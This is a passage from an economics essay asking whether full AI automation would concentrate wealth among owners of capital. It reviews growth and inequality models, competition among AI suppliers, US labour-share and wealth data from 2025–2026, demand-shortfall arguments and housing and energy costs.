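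In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the economy also settles down with wealth very unequally distributed. The largest fortunes arise because some people persistently earn higher returns than others. Owners in the model save most of their income, while workers spend most of theirs. When capital becomes scarce, its return jumps, owners reinvest the extra income, and the stock of capital recovers. Owners' high saving therefore helps to keep the economy steady as well as favouring large fortunes.

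*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019) links automation to large fortunes more generally. In its model, automation makes firms want more capital, and people will supply more only if it earns a higher return, so the return rises permanently. (In Albrecht's baseline, savers supply any amount at the same return, and the return eventually falls back to its original level.) People are born with no assets, save during their lives and consume whatever is left at death. A higher return makes their fortunes grow faster while they are alive.

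In this model, among people who earn the same wage, the thickness of the top tail of incomes, a measure of how far the richest are ahead, equals the capital share after depreciation. This implies that the richest 1 percent of such a group would receive about 4 percent of the group's income if the capital share were 30 percent, 16 percent if it were 60 percent, and 79 percent if it were 95 percent. Nobody in the model inherits anything, and everyone earns the same return, so extreme inequality can arise without inheritance or privileged access to investments once capital's share is very high.

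Moll and colleagues apply the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. It accounts for about 60 percent of the changes in relative wages and also produces stagnant incomes at the bottom and rising capital income at the top. Because they assume that automation explains the whole fall in the labour share over the period, their results show that the mechanism could be large enough to matter, but not how much of the actual rise in inequality it caused.

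### Competition among AI suppliers

Many people expect concentration to come from a simpler source, a few AI companies capturing most of the gains. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market more cheaply than two, among the most capable models. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

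The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that AI development doesn't tend towards monopoly, because a rival content to be slightly behind can enter cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million (not counting the research that made this possible). In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the key invention, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

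Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which world output is $672 trillion and four AI companies have automated about 6 percent of the economy, taking in $10 trillion each. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 percent, like those of grocery stores, so each company earns $100 billion. Their combined profit is about 0.06 percent of world output, and Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality might fall.

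The sketch convincingly answers the fear that AI developers in particular will own everything. It does less to answer that fear about owners in general, because competition removes economic rent but leaves the ordinary return on capital in place. The four companies would pay out the remaining $39.6 trillion, mainly for energy and computing power. Today a good part of such spending becomes wages, but under full automation it would go to the owners of power stations, chip factories and land. Capital's share can approach 100 percent even in the formula used earlier, which assumes perfectly competitive markets. Goldstein and Salib themselves warn that a chip maker or another supplier with market power might capture the gains.

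Competition among AI suppliers can hurt workers, because cheaper AI lowers the ceiling on wages. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), who study how socially minded AI firms would set their prices, find that concerns about distribution and stability become more serious when more suppliers compete.

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue from history that an early lead in ownership need not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners trade assets to people who can use them better, hoarding an asset encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

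These forces disperse market power better than they disperse wealth. Someone who sells an oil field gets paid for it, and when a government breaks up a company, its shareholders usually own the pieces. The invention of substitutes is the strongest part of the argument, because in the past it often enriched people who began with little, such as Carnegie, who started work as a boy in a cotton mill. Trammell and Patel agree that new firms limit the build-up of wealth across generations, since part of their value goes to founders and early employees. They expect this to end when machines that somebody already owns become the entrepreneurs. If a poor person with a good idea could still rent enough machine labour to build a company, some of this turnover in wealth might continue, but anyone with more money could use more machines to look for the same idea.

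### Heirs

The oldest limit on great fortunes is that their owners die and leave them to several children, some of whom waste the money. At a 20 percent return, the gap between a family that saves 90 percent of its income and one that saves half widens about eightfold in a 30-year generation. To keep the gap per heir from growing, the first family would need eight times as many heirs as the second. Dividing the estate between two or three children would offset only part of that. At a 4 percent return, the gap widens by only about 60 percent in a generation, and the same division could easily cancel it out.

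High returns also make it harder to use up a fortune. An heir to $10 billion starts to deplete it by spending more than $500 million a year if it earns 5 percent, but more than $2 billion if it earns 20 percent. He can still fall behind other rich families by spending much less than that, so the richest families would keep changing for some time. Trammell and Patel think a family that squandered its capital could essentially never recover, because its children could not earn a new fortune by working. For the same reason, they expect parents to rely more on trusts that keep descendants from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, so one earning 20 percent could still grow by 15 percent.

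Working life currently also redistributes wealth between generations. Young people with few assets earn wages, save some of them and own capital by the time they retire. Without wages, a child's place in the wealth distribution would depend on how much the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. In Moll and colleagues' model, inequality stays bounded only because people leave nothing to their children. That assumption is clearly too strong today, and trusts and longer lives would make it even less realistic.

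### Broad share ownership

Even if everyone owned shares in the machines, incomes could be very unequal, because some people would own far more than others. Trammell and Patel calculate that if all Americans held their existing wealth in one index fund, a fund that owns a slice of every company, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75 as capital's share of income went to 100 percent. Shareholdings are even more unequal than wealth as a whole, and Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an illustration of where the coefficient might settle if everyone from then on saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

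Even if ownership started out equal, it wouldn't stay equal without some way to maintain it. Suppose every household begins with the same number of shares and earns 20 percent a year, and that a fifth of households save 90 percent of their income while the rest save half. After 50 years, that fifth would own 89 percent of the capital. The other households would hardly be destitute, since their own holdings would have grown more than a hundredfold, but only if they started with enough to live on half their income. A household that had to spend all its income would still own only what it started with.

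## Do the data of 2025 and 2026 show it beginning?

American workers' share of income is at its lowest since the data series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, down from a first estimate of 53.0 percent, which would also have been a record low.

The decline is much older than generative AI. Writing for the financial data company S&P Global, Scheid (2026) reports that the share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent from 2020 to mid-2026. But it has recently become much faster. The share dropped from 55.3 percent in early 2025 to 54.1 percent a year later, and the latest figure is 1.4 points lower still. That is more than 1.5 points a year, against about 0.2 points a year over the previous four decades. (Some of this may be bookkeeping, because the government revised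 its figures for output and pay in September 2026.)

Labour's share falls when hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour and prices combined. Automation should lower the share mainly by raising output per hour, but in the second quarter of 2026 rising prices accounted for most of the fall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate was that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7 percent, output per hour at 1.4 percent and the price of business output at 7 percent. If prices had risen only as fast as pay, the labour share would have fallen about a quarter as much.

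The third quarter looks more like automation. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked didn't change. But quarterly figures vary a lot, and over the whole year output per hour grew by 2.4 percent, barely above its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. In Korinek and Suh's model of full automation, the economy grows by 18 percent a year.

Part of the income that workers lost went to profits. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter, while their labour costs per unit fell slightly. WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026), from a socialist news site, cites a calculation by Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal that corporate profits reached 12.1 percent of gross domestic income (all income earned in the country) in early 2026, the highest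 share since 1950. Higher profits could mean that machines are replacing workers or, as Rognlie warned, that firms are charging more over cost. The comparison with 1950 gives his caution some support, because profits then took a similar share of an economy full of factory workers, and that share later fell.

### What the labour share leaves out

A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, gives a lower figure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure covers the whole economy, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and doesn't count self-employed people's earnings as pay.

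The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share of income covers about 76 percent of the economy, because it leaves out government, non-profit organisations and owner-occupied housing. The Bureau also assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If a dentist who owns her practice earns three times that rate, the Bureau counts the extra as income from capital, although most of it may be payment for her work.

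*The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, focuses mainly on housing. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose by 68 percent and rental income by 92 percent, and ITIF attributes the faster growth of rental income to a shortage of new housing. This is a fair objection to the broader measure, but it can't explain a record low in a measure that excludes owner-occupied homes. Rental income is also too small to have much effect on workers' share. A category that made up 3 percent of income in 2015 and grew by 92 percent, while total income grew by 70 percent, would make up only 3.4 percent now.

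Both measures count depreciation as income from capital, even though that money only replaces worn-out equipment. If firms spend more on AI chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year, capital's share can rise without owners having more left to spend.

Labour's share has fallen elsewhere too. In Japan, the Finance Ministry's annual survey put it at 53.9 percent of value added in the 2024 fiscal year, the lowest in about half a century. The survey covers only companies, so the level isn't comparable with the American one. But Japan's share fell this far before AI could have replaced many workers there, which suggests that other forces are enough to cause such a low.

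### Who owns the wealth

The main source on ownership is a set of quarterly estimates that begins in 1989, described in the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The wealth figures below, for the second quarter of 2026, and the top 1 percent's share of stocks come from Beren (2026), *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*. The poorer half's share of stocks, for the first quarter, comes from *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service.

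| Households | Share of all wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 32.5% | about 51% |
| Next 49 percent | 65.2% | about 48% |
| Poorest 50 percent | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The top 1 percent's share of wealth is the highest on record, up from the 31.7 percent that CBS News reported for the third quarter of 2025. The poorer half's share was 3.5 percent in 1989 and peaked at 4.1 percent in 1992. It fell below 1 percent after the housing crash and has only partly recovered.

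The concentration of stock ownership, however, has hardly changed lately, and the top 1 percent's share may have fallen a little. In 2023, the top 1 percent held 54 percent of public stock and the poorer half held 1 percent. The top 1 percent became richer relative to everyone else largely because the stocks they already owned went up. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 percent at the height of the internet boom in 2000.

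The top 1 percent own half of those stocks, so a 30 percent fall in stock prices would cut their share of all wealth to about 30.5 percent, if nothing else changed. That would more than undo the past year's rise without anybody selling stock. It would help poorer households little, since their share would rise from 2.3 to about 2.4 percent only because everyone else had lost money.

Wealth has grown unevenly even among the very rich. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent. The claim of a lasting order requires evidence that the same people stay on top, which these figures can't provide because the families in each group change.

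The estimates are also less precise than they look. The Fed combines quarterly national totals with a detailed household survey that it runs only every three years, so its estimates of each group's share are least certain between surveys. In a 2025 essay for the Stone Center, a New York research centre on inequality, the economist Paul Krugman warned that estimates of very large fortunes are less reliable than one would like, and that some of the super-rich hide wealth offshore. Hidden wealth would make the true concentration higher than the official estimate.

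*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren 2026) reports that 19 percent of families owned individual stocks in the newest survey, for 2025, and that their typical holding was $30,000, up 83 percent from the previous survey. At a return of 4 percent, that produces $1,200 a year, so most of these families would have little to live on from these stocks alone. Many more families own stocks through retirement accounts and funds, which the $30,000 figure leaves out.

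In the ownership data, only privately held firms show a long, steep trend in the direction the thesis predicts. Most of the rise since 2000 came before the AI boom, though, and its size is uncertain because such firms are hard to value. Trammell and Patel point out that ordinary investors still have some exposure to private firms, because public companies such as Microsoft own stakes in private ones such as OpenAI.

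### Jobs and pay

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is low by historical standards. But the rate counts as unemployed only people who have no job and are looking for one, so it can stay low if people give up looking or take worse jobs. The same report describes hiring as stalled.

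Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US. According to the report, the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 from April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are predicted growth that didn't happen. The gap comes from reduced hiring, with few layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

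The comparison with the trend is the weak point, because if employers hired too many office workers in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, some of the shortfall would have come anyway. The contrast with the rest of the economy is harder to dismiss, because a general slowdown would have hurt other jobs too.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Companies' explanations are poor evidence, since a firm in trouble may prefer to blame AI and a firm that is replacing people with AI may prefer not to say so. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employment is 319,000 jobs above trend, though those jobs depend on the pace of building.

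The strongest evidence that some people have already lost work to AI comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans, to compare age groups in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm at once. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The effect appeared much more in the number of jobs than in pay, and mainly where AI does the work itself instead of helping someone do it. The adjustment can't rule out that firms had another reason to cut junior programmers in particular.

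Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reached the opposite result in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The two results may be compatible, because the Danish survey covered people who already had jobs and would largely miss graduates whom nobody hired. Both studies also end before the AI agents of 2026, so a finding of no effect is less reassuring than it was.

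Pay is still rising, but slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay grew by 0.7 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, less than a third as fast as output per hour. Labor's share of output is shrinking, but pay is not collapsing.

### How economists read the figures

Scheid thinks wider use of AI is at least part of the reason labour's share has dropped. But a Financial Times article of August 2026 describes the labour-market evidence on AI as limited and inconclusive, and notes that some leading economists expect modest effects. The article does treat the question of who receives the gains from new technology as a serious concern. It cites a study of patents from the early 2000s in which workers received 30 cents of each extra dollar an invention produced and 70 cents went to profits. Most of the workers' part went to people who were already well paid.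 If the gains from AI are divided the same way, it could lower labour's share a good deal without replacing many people.

Krugman thinks the important change happened before AI. He argues that the big rise in inequality between 1980 and 2000 came from earnings, and that the main change since then has been "rising oligarchy", in which more of the rewards go to a small group that lives off its assets. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), he argues that the existing inequality of wealth and political influence will magnify the harm AI does, and contrasts this with what might have happened if AI had arrived in the more equal America of the 1950s or 1960s. His account fits the timing of the data better than one that starts with AI. It also gives less support to the claim that automation itself concentrates wealth, because something else was already doing so.

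Milanović and Gilman describe an upper class in which many people are rich from both work and property. Three percent of Americans are in the top tenth for both wages and income from capital, and they make up about 30 percent of the top tenth by income from capital. If the two kinds of income were unrelated, that share would be 10 percent. Berman and Milanović (2020) found in *Homoploutia* that it was 17 percent in 1985.

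This complicates Krugman's picture of a group that lives almost entirely off assets, although the two may describe different people, since the top tenth is a hundred times as large as the top 0.1 percent. It also shows why current data may understate what automation would change. High salaries are now a common way to acquire capital, so the data include people such as a surgeon who buys shares every month, and they suggest that people who work can become owners. Full automation would eliminate the salaries that make this possible.

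### From these figures to a fully automated economy

These figures can't show whether capital could eventually produce without people. Labour's share can fall because firms raise their margins or automate some tasks, even if the remaining work still needs humans. Rising pay doesn't rule out production without people either, since wages can climb until automation is well advanced.

The ownership data are more useful because they show what people would start with. If all income went to capital tomorrow and people received it in proportion to the stocks and funds they hold now, the average household in the top 1 percent would receive about 51 times the national average. The average household in the poorer half would receive about 2 percent of the national average, so national income would have to grow about fiftyfold before that household received what the average household receives today.

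## Would the economy fail because nobody could buy its products?

Most firms sell to households that live on wages. A popular objection to the dystopia thesis is that firms replacing their workers would deprive their own customers of income, so either the economy would collapse or owners would see the danger and stop automating in time.

The objection reached its largest audience in February 2026, when the founder of the investment research firm Citrini Research and an AI entrepreneur published an essay set in 2028. In its scenario, white-collar workers lose their jobs while the owners of computing power grow vastly richer (Brady 2026). The result is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods" (quoted in Fortune 2026). In the scenario, firms respond to weak sales by automating more, which weakens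 sales further, and nothing stops the cycle.

### Why firms would automate anyway

Owners who see this coming might still be unable to stop replacing workers. The economists Falk and Tsoukalas explain why in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026). A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings on wages, but the loss from that worker's lower spending is spread across every firm in the market.

Suppose ten identical firms sell in the same market, and each has 100 tasks to do. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30. People who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their lost income through new work or benefits, and workers spend half their income in this market. Replacing a worker on one task then has these effects:

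- The firm saves $70.
- The worker's income falls by $70, so spending in the market falls by $35.
- Each of the ten firms loses $3.50 in sales, including the one that automated.

The firm gains $66.50 before the cost of fitting AI into its operations. Falk and Tsoukalas assume this cost rises steadily as a firm automates more, and in the example it goes from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. The firm therefore automates 66.5 percent of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 percent.

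If all ten firms stopped automating at 35 percent, each firm's profit would rise by about $610. If they all go to 66.5 percent, it rises by only about $120. But a firm that stopped at 35 percent while its nine rivals went further would end up about $380 worse off than before anyone automated. Each firm does better by going further whatever the others do, so firms are unlikely to keep a promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it. When they all go further, workers lose about 47 percent of their income instead of 25 percent.

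This is a good reason to doubt that owners would restrain themselves, but it doesn't show that the economy would collapse. The firms in the example still earn slightly more than they did without AI. Their joint interest in stopping early also depends on the cost of converting tasks to AI. If no task cost more than $35 to convert, the ten firms would agree to automate everything, because automating each task would save them $70 and lose them $35 in sales. Full automation presumes cheap and abundant machines, so it is close to the case where even perfectly organised owners would have no reason to stop.

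### Which policies change the incentive

In the model, a universal basic income adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not it automates. The firm still saves $70 and loses $3.50, so it automates just as much. A tax on capital income takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Giving workers shares reduces automation a little, because workers spend some of the profit in the market. Even if workers received all the profits, firms in the example would still automate about 64 percent of tasks.

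A tax on each automated task does correct the incentive. In the example the right rate is $31.50, the loss that a firm imposes on its nine rivals, and it brings automation down to 35 percent. (How a government would measure automated tasks, or stop firms from moving them abroad, is a harder matter.)

These results mean that a basic income wouldn't slow the layoffs, but it would still give people money to buy the products. In the model, it raises every firm's sales.

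The most important assumption is that owners spend none of their profits in the market. If they spent half of the $70 that each automated task saves, that $35 would exactly replace what workers had stopped spending. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this but argue that owners are unlikely to spend enough. At first, their model also has AI producing no more than the worker did. If AI produces more, firms automate even further to take sales from one another, although prices then fall and each dollar buys more.

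In Unpopular Front, a political newsletter, John Ganz compares the trap to Marx's account of competition, in which firms must do things that harm them as a class. He also cites the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often buy technology they expect to lower their profits because they fear that rivals will buy it first. But while the race lasts, these purchases create demand for chips and power stations, even as the firms making them lose customers for shoes or software subscriptions.

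### Which owners need customers

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models owners whose interests conflict. People in the model buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Mass production needs skilled staff, so it is profitable only for goods that enough people buy. AI replaces all the skilled staff, which saves their wages but eliminates the middle class that bought the less essential goods.

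Suppose everyone now earns $100 from unskilled work, and each good sells for $10 and costs $4 to make. People buy ten goods, and owners make $60 of profit per person. If the government takes a third of profits and shares it out equally, each person receives $25 and can buy twelve goods, with $5 left towards a thirteenth. The owner who makes the twelfth good earns $4 per customer after tax instead of nothing, while the owner who makes bread, which everyone bought anyway, earns $4 instead of $6. Owners as a group earn $50 per person after tax, down from $60.

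Saint-Paul assumes that owners control policy, so the result depends on how they settle their differences. If one luxury producer set policy alone, he would allow AI and set a basic income just high enough for people to afford his product. If the government couldn't collect enough tax to fund that income, he would restrict AI and preserve the skilled jobs. But if owners compete for influence with money, the result is the policy with the highest total profit for them, which is AI with no redistribution. Producers of necessities outbid everyone else. They would try to block AI only if they expected heavy redistribution to come with it.

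The conclusion is less certain under full automation, because workers in Saint-Paul's model still earn a wage for unskilled work and can buy bread without help. If that wage disappeared too, bakers would need redistribution as much as airlines do. More owners might then support it, but their customers would be spending the owners' own money. If owners give people $100 and get it all back for goods that cost $40 to make, they end up $40 worse off. Unless the machines would otherwise stand idle, owners as a group are better off using them to make things for themselves.

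### An economy that produces for owners

In the fully automated version of the hundred-household example, the ten richest households received $21 million of the $30 million total and spent a tenth of it. Even if the other ninety spent everything they had, consumer spending would come to about $11 million. For the economy to keep running at full capacity, somebody would have to buy the other $19 million of output.

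The owners could buy the output themselves. They could order more robots, power stations and chip factories, or things they want for their own sake, such as estates, private armies, space programmes and monuments. Ancient Egypt built pyramids without a mass market. Firms that made budget airline seats would shrink or switch to other products, and their shareholders would lose money while shareholders of firms that served the owners gained. Competition for status could keep these orders growing even after every owner was comfortable, because an owner who wanted the tallest monument would have to keep building as rivals built taller ones.

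Some very rich people already prefer investing to spending. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to let the company build data centres. Trammell added that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will eventually own most of it, so the economy will mostly produce what they want. If robots did the building, investment could boom while almost none of the money reached people without capital, so rapid growth would be poor evidence that most people were doing well.

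A government can also buy products itself. Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* compares the state to a heart that pumps money around the economy. The state taxes automated firms, buys missiles from some of them and pays welfare to people who spend it in automated supermarkets. The sums needn't be large relative to such an economy. A tax totaling $3 million on the hundred households, a tenth of their combined income, would fund payments of $60,000 to each of the poorest fifty. With their income from capital, they would have $75,000, more than they had before automation.

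This shows that keeping ordinary people as customers would be affordable, but not that anyone would have a reason to do it. The government could spend the same $3 million on missiles and keep the machines just as busy.

### Slumps that end and slumps that last

Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to the idea of Ghost GDP because every dollar of output is by definition someone's income. Owners save the income they don't consume, and those savings finance investment. He also rejects the claim that nothing would slow the spiral, because when AI makes a service cheaper, people can buy more of it or have money left for something else.

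Every dollar of output is somebody's income, so income can't vanish from the accounts. But this is true at any level of output, and it was true of the United States in 1933, during the Depression. To show that the economy wouldn't fail for lack of buyers, one must also show that owners' savings would become investment quickly enough.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas gives an example in which production is limited by how much the owners want to consume. On an imaginary island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Machines take over both jobs, and the workers' income falls to nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

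Imas then works through an example with a larger economy. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Labour's share falls from 60 to 5 percent, while lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income from 38 to 40. Output drops from 100 to about 52. With these figures, output falls below 100 once labour's share is below about 57 percent. The American share has fallen by nearly ten points since the 1980s and output has kept growing, so other spending has evidently made up the difference.

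The version just described leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, investment has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to prevent a slump. Interest rates would normally fall until firms wanted to borrow that much. But rates can't go far below zero, since savers can hold cash instead. If even a zero rate doesn't produce enough investment, output falls until owners' savings have shrunk to match investment.

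A slump of this kind is plausible during the transition. Firms could lay people off within months, while new power stations take years to plan and build. People who lost their jobs might default on their mortgages, and the losses would make lenders cautious just when firms needed to borrow. Governments could shorten the slump by spending more or sending people money, and it would end once investment caught up.

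A sudden stop in AI spending could also cause a slump. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, rejects the claim that AI spending alone kept the United States out of recession in early 2025, but thinks it could come to do so. He finds that rising share prices have done more than data centre construction to support spending, and he considers both fragile.

A slump would become permanent only if owners had all they wanted and found nothing worth investing in, even at the lowest possible interest rate, and governments did nothing about it for decades. Imas thinks this combination very unlikely, and Trammell and Patel agree. A lack of worthwhile investments is especially hard to reconcile with full automation. If output grew 18 percent a year, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and each dollar of yearly output needed three dollars of capital, as Imas assumes,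 growth alone would require new investment equal to 54 percent of output.

High returns concentrate ownership fastest, but they also give owners a reason to invest their savings, so runaway concentration and a permanent shortage of customers are unlikely to occur together. Even if the shortage occurred, it wouldn't necessarily end the dystopia. On Imas's island, the owners still have all the fish and coconuts they want after the collapse, and the idle machines give them no reason to share. The workers could go back to fishing by hand for one another, but only if the owners let them use the shore.

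An economy can also shrink permanently even if every product is sold. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which workers save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings fund the country's capital. As software replaces programmers, wages and saving fall. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then settles 4.2 percent below where it began, with 65 percent less capital. The loss disappears when people save a much larger share of their wages. This decline occurs only if the people who receive the gains save too little, whereas in the missing-customers argument they save too much.

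In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, total consumption and the capital stock both end up lower in a scenario that combines narrow ownership, rapid obsolescence and workers who struggle to retrain. Every market in the model clears, so the decline is not caused by a lack of buyers. The scenario is a stress test, and its most important numbers are assumed, including the rate at which equipment wears out, which is about three times what it would be without automation. With broader ownership, stronger productivity gains and less obsolescence, consumption and capital rise instead. A rough comparison with American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two outcomes.

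## Would most people be poor, or only much less rich than the owners?

If the economy grew enormously, a small share of its output could make everyone comfortable. The United States produces about $30 trillion a year and has about 340 million people. If output grew tenfold and a tenth of it went to everyone in equal parts, each person would receive about $88,000 a year, which is as much as the country now produces per person.

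People on $88,000 a year would be in relative poverty, because they would have far less than others in the same society, but not in absolute poverty, which means lacking necessities such as food, housing and heating. If the other $270 trillion went to people in proportion to the stocks and funds that American households hold now, someone in the richest 1 percent would receive an average of about $40 million a year. Someone in the poorer half would receive an average of $17,000 on top of the $88,000.

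This comfort depends on growth. A tenth of today's output would be only $8,800 per person. Output would grow tenfold in 14 years at 18 percent a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, but would take 116 years at 2 percent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects growth to be the easier part and has written that the key challenge will be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

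Even with that growth, somebody has to hand over the money every year. Land, energy and housing must not become so expensive that they use up the money, and the recipients need some way to keep the income once they rely on it.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter much. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, and asks why people who have every material thing they want should mind not owning the robots. But the owner of a robot bakery that could feed the whole country has no financial reason to feed people who can't pay. Even if a loaf costs a cent, someone has to decide to give those people bread. Zvi, responding to a similar faith in markets, accepts that prices would fall and quality would rise, but says "anyone without enough capital starves anyway". He thinks a very small tax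 would be enough to prevent this.

### Land, energy and housing

Machines can make more cars and clothes but not much more land. About 5 percent of income now goes to owners of natural resources, and Trammell and Patel think that share may stay low for a long time. They presume it would eventually rise to 100 percent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories.

Rents would climb even if that part stayed at 5 percent. An equal share of the country's natural resources would cost each American about $4,400 a year now. With ten times the income and the same land, it would cost $44,000. Suppose a person needs a quarter of an equal share for a home, food and power:

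| Part of income that pays for natural resources | Cost of an equal share | Cost of a quarter of it | Left from $88,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $44,000 | $11,000 | $77,000 |
| 20% | $176,000 | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| 40% | $353,000 | $88,000 | Nothing |
| 100% | $882,000 | $221,000 | $132,000 too little |

More growth wouldn't help the people in the last two rows, because doubling output again would double both their allowance and their rent. They would need a larger fraction of output, or technology to house and feed them with less land and energy. If machines halved the land and energy a person needs, the allowance would cover them until 80 percent of income went to natural resources. In the very long run, then, people who received a small enough fraction of income could become poor in absolute terms, however large the economy was.

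That point is probably far off. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. If that land became 100 times more expensive, the same money would buy four acres, which is plenty for a house. Much of the value of a city home comes from being near other people, and people without jobs don't need to live near work. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid for the most beautiful beaches and ignore the ordinary houses around Kansas City. Energy could become a problem sooner, since data centres already compete for it. Tenants are also more exposed than homeowners.

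### Whether it matters that others have far more

Zvi would happily accept an income of $10 million a year in a world where other people owned galaxies. He thinks how much people can consume matters most, and inequality of wealth isn't a problem in itself. The economist Tom Holden, whom he cites, argues that only inequality of consumption matters. The two kinds of inequality can differ a great deal. In the fully automated version of the hundred-household example, a household in the top ten had 140 times the income of a poorer one but saved 90 percent of it, so it consumed only 14 times as much. Zvi replies that much investment is in effect consumption, for example if a billionaire built a space programme because he wanted one.

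Thompson is less consistent, because he thinks abundance would be wonderful for everyone but also says that happiness depends on how people compare with others. When he flew at about ten, he felt privileged because many of his friends in his small Wisconsin town had never been on a plane. People now compare themselves with strangers on private jets on Instagram, and he thinks this makes them feel worse off although they have more. He concludes that Trammell and Patel's worry comes down to envy, and that if envy survives automation, so will the desire for human company and human work.

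Researchers have found evidence that both relative and absolute income matter. In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. The choice was hypothetical, but Erzo Luttmer found a similar pattern in American survey data in *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005). When people's neighbours earned more, their reported happiness fell by about as much as if their own income had dropped by a similar amount. Matthew Killingsworth (2021), however, found that Americans' day-to-day happiness kept rising with income well above $75,000 a year. Zvi also cites a review of many studies in Nature, which concluded that economic inequality isn't by itself associated with poor well-being or mental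 health.

These findings are compatible if people mostly compare themselves with those around them. A society can be very unequal without making its members unhappy if few of them meet the very rich. If everyone around her lived on the same $88,000, a person might mind a distant trillionaire less than she now minds a colleague's raise. Envy is therefore a fairly weak reason to fear this outcome. Zvi thinks people are often right to fear inequality because it leads to power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires only wanted to refine their gadgets and didn't buy political influence, but no longer says this of all of them.

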